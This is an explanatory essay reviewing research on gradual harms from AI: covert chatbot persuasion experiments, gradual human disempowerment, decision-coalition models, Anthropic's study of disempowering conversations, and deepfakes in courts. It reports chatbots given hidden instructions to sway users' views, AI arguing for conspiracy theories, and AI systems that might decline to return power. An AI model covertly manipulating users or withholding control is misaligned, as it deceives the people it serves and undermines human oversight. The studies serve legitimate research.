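AI systems can persuade people who agree to a conversation. In experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than championship debaters and professional canvassers. But Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies.

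In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested slow persuasion under more natural conditions. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks for people to get used to the chatbot, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions, and at the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

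Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no effect. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was barely detectable and about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics because so few people were hearing the argument. Even for people who did hear it, Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing remark in a chat about something else is probably much less persuasive than a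 sustained argument.

The effect also did not clearly grow from week to week. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but Velez and colleagues found no evidence that their opinions shifted more.

Another part of the study suggests that such effects fade. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which described it favourably to some of them. Three weeks later, the effect on their opinions was about 40% smaller. If the effect always faded at that rate, steady persuasion would have at most about two and a half times the effect of three weeks of persuasion. The effect would level off, as the damage did in the first benefits office. This calculation relies on a single measurement of fading, but it shows how persuasion could continue for years without its effect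 continuing to grow.

The experiment is good evidence against one form of the accumulative hypothesis, in which a company quietly changes its chatbot's instructions and shifts its users' politics a little each week until the total shift is large. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

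The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues is much weaker evidence about manipulation in general. The researchers kept the chatbot's instructions restrained and did not train the model to be more persuasive, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive information. The study was also short compared with Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many sources manipulate people at once over years. On the other hand, the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to change their minds easily, and they paid participants to use the chatbot often. The 21-point result shows that AI can change opinions quickly when people do discuss an issue with it, but the change was measured immediately afterwards and may not have lasted.

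In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people lose any shared way of establishing what is true, which does more damage than a change in their opinions about a policy. This can happen even to someone who never changes their mind about basic income. The experiment also did not measure that loss, or any of the economic and security harms.

Some evidence suggests that people can repair this kind of damage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI systems argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The conversations substantially increased belief in the theories, but later corrections reversed the effect. However, the researchers knew exactly whom the AI had misled and about what, and outside an experiment someone would have to find that out first.

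### Would it be enough for AI to stop improving?

If accumulated harms from ordinary AI systems can cause a collapse, humanity could face an existential risk even if nobody builds a superintelligence. This possibility matters for *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any that have such goals.

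Cappelen and colleagues treat these as four layers of safety, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive. For example, if each layer had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones failed, humanity would have a 1 in 16 chance of not surviving.

Vredenburgh replies in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that humanity could still be at risk even if a layer holds. If AI stopped improving tomorrow because the science was too hard, banks, armies and governments could keep installing existing systems, and the connections between those systems could still make society fragile. Her banking example fits here too, because a financial crisis can happen even if no single bank is powerful enough to manipulate the world economy. Her reasoning seems to apply to the last two layers as well, since a search for systems with the goal of destroying humanity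 would miss a model that misjudges small shops.

Cappelen and colleagues could answer by appealing to their definitions. They call AI extremely powerful if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, and they accept that millions of human-level systems might be as dangerous as one superintelligence. If existing systems could together destroy humanity, then AI would already be extremely powerful, and the first layer would have failed. But this answer makes the first layer much harder to rely on, because a halt in progress would no longer be enough. Someone would also have to show that the systems already in use are safe in combination.

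Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would lead to a ban in time. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and a small change to the system could not have prevented it. Accumulating harms will often meet none of these conditions. For example, if one family wrongly loses a benefit, the harm is small, an official shares the blame, and the developer can promise a fix.

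A regulator who wanted a ban might therefore be tempted to keep safety rules loose and wait for a worse accident. Vredenburgh objects that this would use the victims merely as a means of protecting other people. It would also be risky, because the accident would have to be bad enough to persuade governments but not bad enough to destroy humanity.

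## Could people lose control of their institutions without any collapse?

Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in an obvious collapse, but people could also lose control of a society that keeps working, with regular elections and a growing economy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment* in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. People gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in the roles that gave them that influence.

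They first argue that institutions serve people partly because voters, courts and customers have some control over them. Institutions have also needed people, which gives even a selfish employer or ruler a reason to treat people tolerably. A company needs staff, who can quit. A government needs people to pay taxes and carry out its orders, and a television channel needs people to make its programmes and watch them.

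AI could remove much of this need without anyone wanting that result. A firm that keeps its human staff out of loyalty will have higher costs than a rival that replaces them, so it will either lose business or replace its staff too. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its designers intended, whereas in Christiano's story, machines pursue targets that differ from what people want.

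### The economy, culture and the state

Most people influence what an economy produces by earning wages and spending them. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods a year and pays 60 of them to workers. After automation, it produces 300 and pays workers 30. Its GDP has tripled, but workers can buy only half as much as before, so firms would increasingly produce for the owners of AI, for governments and for each other.

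Dividends or public benefits could more than replace workers' wages, but they wouldn't replace the bargaining power that comes with a job. Nurses who want a raise can threaten to strike, while people living on a benefit have no work to withhold.

In culture, an idea used to spread only if people chose to repeat it. That gave them some protection against harmful ideas, although many spread anyway. If AI systems write most of the news, songs and jokes, and also choose who sees them, an idea could spread because it holds attention, even if it benefits no one. The eight-week chatbot experiment is a reason to doubt that this would change people's opinions quickly, though it tested only one chatbot.

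Rulers' dependence on people is most visible when people refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and their leaders declared a new government. Unions called a general strike, many civil servants ignored the new government's orders, and it fell within days. If the civil service had been automated, access to its computer systems would have mattered more to the rebels than the cooperation of officials.

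### Why protections might fail

Each of these areas could in principle protect people from losses in the others. For example, voters can support taxes on AI companies, and customers can boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one area can also weaken the others, because money influences politics and culture, and culture affects what voters and customers will accept.

Suppose a country passes a law requiring a person to decide every benefits claim. Decisions take weeks, while a neighbouring country's AI system takes seconds. Claimants who get instant answers everywhere else complain about the wait. The companies that sell such systems pay a growing share of the country's taxes, fund election campaigns and can threaten to move abroad. Parliament eventually repeals the law in a free vote, with public support. Nobody has broken a rule, but economic and cultural pressure has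 undone a protection the state provided.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without a triggering event. Each step is an ordinary purchase, layoff or change in the law, and most bring benefits, so economic output can rise throughout. Among the usual measures of how a country is doing, employment might be the only one that worsens.

But competition is much stronger in some places than in others. A supermarket may fail within a few years if its rivals are cheaper, whereas a country has only one parliament and one highest court, and neither goes bankrupt for being slow. Many countries still use juries, though a judge alone would be quicker and cheaper. Societies can evidently keep slow and expensive human participation for a long time where they value it. Competition between countries makes this harder, most of all in war, where an army that waits for human approval may lose.

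### Counting who can decide

Alvin Moon, a mathematician, and Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, try to make this loss of control measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group that gets its way whenever all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

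Suppose a planning committee has five members and decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. AI systems then replace the human members one at a time.

| Humans | AI systems | All-human coalitions of three | Mixed coalitions of three | All-AI coalitions of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
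| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although four of the five members are still human. After the second, humans can decide without AI votes only if all three agree. The third replacement also changes just one seat, but after it the humans can no longer decide anything without AI votes, and the AI systems can decide without the humans.

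In a group of three AI systems and two remaining humans, the humans still have some power because they can tip the vote when the AI systems disagree. But if all three AI systems are copies of one model and always vote alike, the humans' votes never matter. The influence of the last few people in a group depends on how varied the AI systems are, not just on how many seats people hold.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. One metric would not be enough, because AI can reduce human influence in several ways. Under *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If the five-person committee loses two members and does not replace them, a majority falls from three people to two. Under *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain votes. If six AI systems join the original five people, nobody loses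 a seat, but a majority is now six, so the AI systems can decide alone and the people can't.

The remaining pathway is *agenda control*, in which AI chooses the options that people see. Suppose an AI system sorts through 40 possible routes for a road and shows the committee three. The committee is still entirely human and has all ten of its coalitions, but it can't choose any of the other 37 routes. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism, because people wouldn't know about the excluded options. Human officials also draw up shortlists, so the added risk from AI depends on whether the committee finds an AI system's list harder to question than an official's.

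In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Nobody can then change anything, including the rules about who decides, without every member's agreement. This definition doesn't imply that AI is in control. A human dictator would satisfy it, and so would five people who decide everything unanimously, since their only decisive coalition is all five of them. Anyone using it as a warning sign would also need to check who belongs to the coalition.

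The mathematics can't show whether any real society is approaching this state. Counting seats overstates human control when an official approves every AI recommendation unread, and understates it when an AI delegate votes exactly as its owner instructs. Most committees answer to someone. If a city council appointed the planning committee, it can dismiss the three AI members. The loss becomes permanent only if people have also lost control at every higher level, up to whoever can change the constitution.

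Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations:

- Researchers should test how new AI systems affect who makes decisions, as they already test for dangerous capabilities. RAND is developing "agency audits" for this.
- Policymakers should consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure.
- Organisations and governments should track the make-up of these coalitions over time, because no single change looks catastrophic.
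- Organisations should assess whether they could return decisions to people, which means keeping the necessary expertise.

The five-member committee would need at least three humans, and even that would not protect against agenda control. The last recommendation is probably the most useful, because it directly concerns whether people could reverse the loss. For example, a benefits office could switch off its AI system for a week each year to see whether staff can still decide claims.

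### What people hand over to a chatbot

The largest study of how AI affects people's control over their own judgment is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this study and the paper on gradual disempowerment.

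They looked for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has it if it could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For beliefs, a severe case might be Claude confirming someone's delusion about a government plot. For actions, it means that someone hands over many decisions in different parts of their life. The approximate rates, mostly from Anthropic's own summary, were:

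| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but heavy use of chatbots can still produce many of them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs, or nearly 28 million a year. These are counts of conversations, not people, and some users probably account for many of them.

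They are also cases of potential harm, and the researchers found signs of actual harm less often. About 1 conversation in 2,100 showed someone adopting a distorted belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs of a distorted action, such as regret over a message that Claude had drafted. The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

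The ratings could also be too high or too low. The AI model's ratings were within one severity level of human raters' in over 95% of cases, but this counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. Because severe cases are so rare, a few mistakes per thousand conversations could change the estimate a lot. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

The trend data come from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't be the whole explanation. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people giving ratings may have changed. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users also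 have fewer of them to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

Users often wanted Claude to judge for them, which is the finding most relevant to gradual disempowerment. They asked what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and they usually accepted the answer. They gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A company that relied on ratings would get little warning of that second kind of harm. In a separate test, Anthropic's standard training signal, a model that predicts which answers people prefer, neither corrected the problem nor made it much worse.

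The study can't show whether people are losing control of institutions. It looked at conversations one at a time, so it could not follow a person over several months, let alone a government department over several years. It also measured something other than influence over institutions. An official might get terrible relationship advice from a chatbot and still run the tax office well. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, where disempowerment potential was close to zero. Yet a programmer who loses a job to AI has lost influence in the sense that Kulveit and colleagues mean, and may understand exactly what happened without being able to change it.

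Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this difference. As a possible link, they suggest that teams of people and AI assistants may outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### Would the loss be permanent?

The step from losing influence to losing it permanently is the weakest part of the argument. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that they will keep or regain meaningful influence once a process that threatens it has begun. A country under foreign occupation might score 0.1 on the first and 0.9 on the second. A free country that was handing over powers it could never take back might have the reverse scores. Even a perfect count of decisive coalitions would mostly be evidence about current influence.

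Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to recover from the end state. AI systems would be in control and might not give power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive and complicated.

Lost skills and high costs would make recovery slow but not impossible. People can relearn things from books, from the few who still know them or from AI itself. Recovery would be harder if they had stopped learning altogether. In an economic model from MIT, very accurate AI can lead people to stop learning and push a community's shared knowledge past a tipping point. The loss of power could become permanent if AI systems refused to return it, but this assumes that they hold the power themselves. If they still obey their owners, the owners could return it.

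Sahoo (2026) gives a more detailed account in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. Governments spend their money and staff on whichever crisis is most visible, so they lose the experts who plan ahead. Governments then rely on AI to fill the gap and lose still more expertise. Below some level of capacity, rebuilding costs more than any government is willing to pay. People still vote, but their votes no longer affect much. In Sahoo's simulation, governments reach that level in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions.

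Those figures come from equations Sahoo chose, not from data on real governments, and the result depends on the assumption that no government will pay to rebuild. Sahoo recommends constitutionally protected budgets for long-term planning and mandatory human deliberation on major decisions. A government willing to adopt these measures would already be behaving differently from the simulated ones.

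A better argument for permanence follows from the starting point of Kulveit and colleagues. When people have won back power, they have often done so by refusing to cooperate, as the German strikers did in 1920. If institutions no longer need people's work, taxes or obedience, a strike achieves nothing. Losing this leverage is like the dangerous kind of damage in the benefits office, because it weakens people's ability to repair harm. The argument applies fully only once AI can do nearly everything a state needs, including policing. Until then, some groups of workers, perhaps even fairly small ones, could still bring down a government.

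### Law, ownership and votes

Critics of the argument reply that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they own a lot and vote in large numbers, and politicians are nervous about cutting their pensions. Everyone could end up in a similar position. If people own the companies that run AI, tax the profits and elect the governments that make the rules, they can stay in control even when AI does the work.

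*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* extends this reply to culture. It argues that even if AI produces most of what people watch and read, humans will determine what sells if they have most of the money. People who fall for manipulative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who choose better. In Anthropic's data, most people who acted on false beliefs didn't seem to realise it, but this could still work because their friends might notice. It would work less well if nearly everyone had the same problem, since there would be few good examples to copy.

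AI can also gain power without taking it from humans. Bales makes this point about AI systems that seize power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, but it applies when AI gains power gradually too. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make.

But the comparison with pensioners is imperfect, because they live in countries that still need workers, soldiers and police officers, most of whom expect to draw a pension one day. Nobody knows how secure pensions would be in a country that needed none of these people. Ownership has a similar problem, because shares are only worth something if a state enforces the owner's rights. Many people also own no shares, and those who do may be unable to judge what an AI-run company is doing in their name.

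Oil-rich countries provide a partial test, because their governments can also fund themselves without taxing most citizens. Many of these governments are authoritarian, and political scientists disagree about how much of that is due to oil. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it still is. It put much of the money into a public fund, and its voters still choose the government that controls the fund. But Norway still needed its people's work and taxes, so it is only weak evidence about a country that needs neither.

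*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that economic power will become concentrated among some humans, but that humanity as a whole will not lose it. That seems more likely as long as AI systems do what their owners want. A small group with automated factories and police would have little need for the majority's consent, and the majority might have no way to take power back. But some people would still be in control and could choose to share power, so this differs from the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

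Whether the law can prevent either outcome may depend on when governments act. *Don't Tread on Me*, from the American think tank the Stimson Center, argues that AI will undermine democratic accountability unless federal law restores it. Legislators are more likely to pass such a law, and companies to obey it, while both still depend on people who could refuse to work for them.

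## Do AI fakes wear away trust in recorded evidence?

Laws can keep people in control of their institutions only if courts, journalists and voters can establish what happened, and they now rely heavily on recordings to do that. A fake recording harms the person it depicts and also makes every genuine recording weaker evidence, because viewers have to consider that it might be fake too.

Suppose a tenant says her landlord threatened her, and she has a recording. Before hearing it, a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the threat happened. If it did happen, a recording would exist 90% of the time. So out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true, and 90 of those tenants have a genuine recording. The other 900 claims are false, so any recording of the threat is a fake.

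If a matching fake exists in 0.1% of those 900 cases, there is about one fake for 90 genuine recordings, and the judge can be 99% sure that the threat happened. At 1% there are nine fakes, and the probability is 91%. At 10% there are 90 fakes, as many as genuine recordings, and the probability is 50%. An honest tenant's recording proves much less when fakes are common, even though the recording itself is the same.

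The loss is worst for events that people find hard to believe:

| Chance of a matching fake if the event did not happen | Event thought 1% likely beforehand | Event thought 10% likely | Event thought 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 50% | 90% |

Whether recorded evidence stays trustworthy depends on how often people fake footage of particular events that did not happen, not on the share of all video that is AI-generated. Faking such footage takes a motive as well as a tool. Hardly anyone would forge a clip of a neighbour parking badly, so such clips may stay trustworthy even if forging them is free.

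The judge also has to guess this rate. A judge who thinks it is 10% when it is really 0.1% will be only 50% sure of something they should be 99% sure of. Exaggerated fear of fakes can therefore weaken genuine evidence as much as the fakes themselves do.

### The liar's dividend

Guilty people can take advantage of that fear. In 2019 the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the *liar's dividend*. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by real evidence can dismiss it as fake. The tactic doesn't require good fakes. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

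*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether such claims work. The experiments presented real scandals involving American politicians, in text to 11,820 participants and in video to 3,467. Participants then saw an invented response from the politician. The researchers compared responses that called the story fake with an apology, a plain denial and no response.

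When people had read about the scandal, calling it fake increased support for the politician, including among voters of different parties. This worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as a plain denial. The claim mostly failed when people had watched a video, but in one of the two video studies, a version designed to rally supporters against the politician's opponents helped discredit the scandal. In another experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain.

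Schiff and colleagues expected these claims to reduce trust in the media but generally found no such effect. The claims had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal, so some participants may have supported the politician out of loyalty without being persuaded that the story was false.

This is fairly good evidence that video still had most of its power to persuade at the time of the experiments. But the paper came out in February 2024, and fakes have improved a great deal since. The experiments also measured immediate reactions, whereas the worry is about how people will react after hearing "that's a deepfake" for ten years.

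### Can people spot the fakes?

Several recent studies suggest that people can no longer rely on their eyes to spot fakes. *DF26* (2026) introduces a new collection of deepfakes and reports 232 sessions in which a participant judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake. The clips came from the new collection and two similar ones. Participants recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the other two collections but only 52.6% in the new one, barely better than a coin toss. They also called about a quarter of the genuine clips fake.

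A judge would gain little by looking closely at a clip. Participants accepted 76% of the genuine clips in the new collection, but also 47% of the fakes. At those rates, if the judge in the tenant's case is 50% confident that the clip is genuine and then decides it looks real, that confidence should rise to only about 62%.

Longer clips with sound may help people tell real videos from deepfakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants did better, correctly identifying 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes. But they were just as confident when judging deepfakes as when judging real videos, so a viewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a clip is genuine.

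Knowing the person on screen may not help people spot a deepfake. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) found that people's judgments, brain activity and eye movements did not differ reliably between real and fake videos. Participants did worst on high-quality fakes of familiar people, judging only 23% of them correctly. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of photorealistic fake faces in still images, and in many of them untrained people did about as well as chance.

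None of these studies measures whether people trust recordings less than they used to. Participants in a detection test know they are looking for fakes, so they probably call more genuine clips fake than they would at home. To measure a decline, researchers would have to show similar people the same genuine recordings year after year, preferably among ordinary news.

Without that kind of data, people mostly argue from impressions. A cybersecurity expert told CBS News in October 2026 that "when you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything". In August, Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt argued that the European Union's AI Act, which has led AI companies to watermark their models' output, was "aimed at a threat that never really materialized". It seems clear that people have become worse at spotting the best fakes, but we don't yet know whether they have also become more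 suspicious of everything else.

### What courts have seen so far

A California court was one of the first to catch a deepfake submitted as testimony. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, the plaintiffs asked in March 2025 for a judgment without a trial and submitted videos of supposed witnesses. Judge Victoria Kolakowski grew suspicious. According to EDRM, a legal technology organisation, the face in two of the videos lacked expression and the footage looped, while another exhibit seemed to show the same woman in a real conversation. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs were representing themselves and that the judge also wrote that the woman seemed "generally robotic".

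At a hearing in June, one plaintiff said some of the witnesses were dead or that she could not contact them. In September the judge imposed a terminating sanction, which ends a lawsuit as a punishment (eDiscovery Today, *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*, 2025). The judge refused to reconsider in November.

A good fake in 2026 probably wouldn't have the visual flaws, but asking where the witnesses were would work just as well against a perfect fake.

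Other courts have handled the problem in different ways. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes several cases considered by the committee of judges and lawyers who draft evidence rules for the US federal courts. A New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had properly authenticated. One of its judges objected that this would force everyone to prove that their evidence is not fake. A federal court in Virginia let a witness vouch for a video despite a credible challenge. In another case, a man accused of sexual assault said a video of the alleged assault was a deepfake, and the court let the jury decide how much weight to give the video.

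Such disputes are still rare. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 (under 2%) had dealt with a deepfake challenge. However, more than half of the judges surveyed did not respond, and the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. State courts may see more of these disputes, especially in family cases. In one worrying anecdote from the survey, a defendant admitted fabricating a recording that had led to criminal charges against someone else.

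Lawyers in Canada also expect more fake evidence and more accusations that real evidence is fake, as Mach reports in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (2026). But nothing in the survey comes close to the scenario imagined at the start, in which judges stop giving any weight to video.

### The proposed rules

Under current US federal rules, a party only needs enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that a recording is what the party says it is. A witness who recognises the people in a video can be sufficient. This made much more sense when a realistic video of someone usually meant that somebody had filmed them. A witness can now correctly recognise a person in faked footage of something that never happened.

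Furman's committee has drafted a new Rule 901(c), which would require anyone who calls a recording an AI fake to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the other side would have to convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not genuine. A witness who recognises the people in it would usually not be enough.

The first step protects against the liar's dividend, because a lawyer can't vaguely suggest fakery and leave the other side to pay for an expert. In the tenant's case, simply mentioning that deepfakes exist should not raise the judge's assumed rate of fakes from 1% to 10%. Judges already have some power to block such suggestions. In one earlier case, a court barred a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case.

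Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could produce enough evidence to pass the first step if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, replied that there can be other signs, such as which device a file came from or whether it sits among genuine files. That answer is reasonable when the other side can examine the device, but not when they have only a copy.

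Some members of the committee doubted that a new rule was necessary, because forgeries have always been hard to detect, judges have long experience with them, and submitting one is a crime. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, thought AI fakes were different because they are so easy to make, so hard to detect and, as audio or video, so persuasive to a jury. The survey gives the sceptics a good reason to wait, but waiting is risky because the process is slow. Even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect until December 2028.

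A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that is openly presented as AI output, such as a program's assessment of whether two artworks are similar. It would apply the standards for human experts when no expert testifies about the result. Of the 59 written public comments on the first draft, three supported it without reservation, 27 favored changes and 27 opposed it.

Neither rule was in force in late 2026. In May, the committee put off both for further study with technical experts and trial lawyers. In June, the committee above it sent Rule 707 back for revision, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In October, OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts, IBTimes UK reported. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing"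 the whole project by early November.

### Would the loss last?

An uncorroborated recording has probably lost some of its value as evidence permanently. Even if people stopped making fakes, the tools would still exist, and a sensible judge would have to allow for their use. But courts can recover even if that value never returns, because they had other ways of establishing facts long before photography.

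The oldest way to check a recording is to ask someone else who was there. Suppose fakes are common enough that the tenant's recording gives only a 50% probability that the threat was made, and a neighbour then testifies to hearing it through the wall. If the neighbour would say so 80% of the time when there was a threat and 8% of the time when there wasn't, the probability rises to 91%. One fairly reliable witness can therefore offset a tenfold increase in fakes. But the neighbour must know about the threat independently of the recording. Someone who has only watched the video and thinks it looks right adds very little.

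A *chain of custody* is a record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence between its collection and the trial. If police collect a shop's security footage the same day, a forger would need access to the camera system or help from someone on the record. The record offers little protection against forgery for a clip that has passed through six group chats before police collect it.

*Signed provenance* builds a similar record into the file. When a camera takes a picture, it calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the fingerprint no longer matches. The main standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), can also record later edits.

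A valid signature is good evidence that a particular device produced the file and that nobody has secretly altered it since. It doesn't prove that the scene was real, because a forger can point the camera at a screen or hire actors. Someone who steals the device's signing key can also sign any file.

Signatures can also make matters worse for people who don't have them. Suppose half of all phones sign their recordings and forgers can't produce a valid signature. A tenant with a signed recording then has very strong evidence. But in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, only 45 genuine recordings are now unsigned, while a 10% rate of fakes still produces 90 forgeries. An unsigned recording therefore has a 33% chance of being genuine, down from 50% before anyone had signatures. Signing would protect people whose phones support it but make recordings from old or cheap phones less credible, at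 least until nearly all phones could sign.

Fear of fakes might also lead institutions to make fewer genuine recordings. The US federal judiciary's policymaking body has long opposed cameras in its courtrooms, and in 2026 it cited deepfakes in opposing them, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*. If other institutions did the same, there would be fewer trustworthy recordings to check doubtful ones against, much as the benefits office ran short of reliable files.

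### Where repair is weakest

Nobody can go back and sign old recordings at the moment of filming, but an archive can publish dated fingerprints of its files today, which would prove that nobody forged them later. Famous footage is already fairly safe because many libraries and broadcasters have held copies since before generative AI existed. The danger is greater for a file that turns up on an old laptop in 2040, when the people in it are dead. If nobody made a dated copy in time, it may never be possible to establish whether the file is real.

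Phone footage of abuses is vulnerable for a different reason. In 2020 Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident, but a teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck. To anyone who trusted the police account, this was an unlikely event, like those in the first column of the table, where the probability falls from 90% to 8% as fakes become common. Other bystanders, police body cameras and autopsies supported the video in that case. Under a government that controls the police, the morgue and the courts, people may have no access to other evidence. Witnesses may be too frightened to speak, and a signature that identifies a phone could put its owner in danger.

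In a fast-moving conflict, proof that a video is genuine may arrive too late. Schiff and colleagues describe a case in Gabon, where a video showed the president looking healthy and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke an attempted coup. The coup failed, but soldiers deciding what to do that night could not have waited a week for a forensic report. A later investigation can correct the historical record, but by then people may have died because others disbelieved a genuine video.

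## Can skills lost to AI become impossible to recover?

If using AI erodes people's skills, they become less able to fix other problems, because most repair depends on skill. A court that no longer trusts video can go back to questioning witnesses and examining devices, as long as somebody still knows how. A hospital can switch off a faulty AI system only if its doctors can manage without it, and a benefits office can correct its files only if someone there can still decide a claim.

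*Deskilling* is losing a skill because a machine now does the work, while *never-skilling* is failing to acquire the skill at all. A pilot who has barely flown by hand for ten years may need only some time in a simulator to recover. Someone who trained entirely on autopilot has no manual skill to recover, and if a whole generation trains that way, eventually nobody can teach the next one.

### Do doctors get worse when AI helps them?

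The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through a patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the camera's video and mark anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one.

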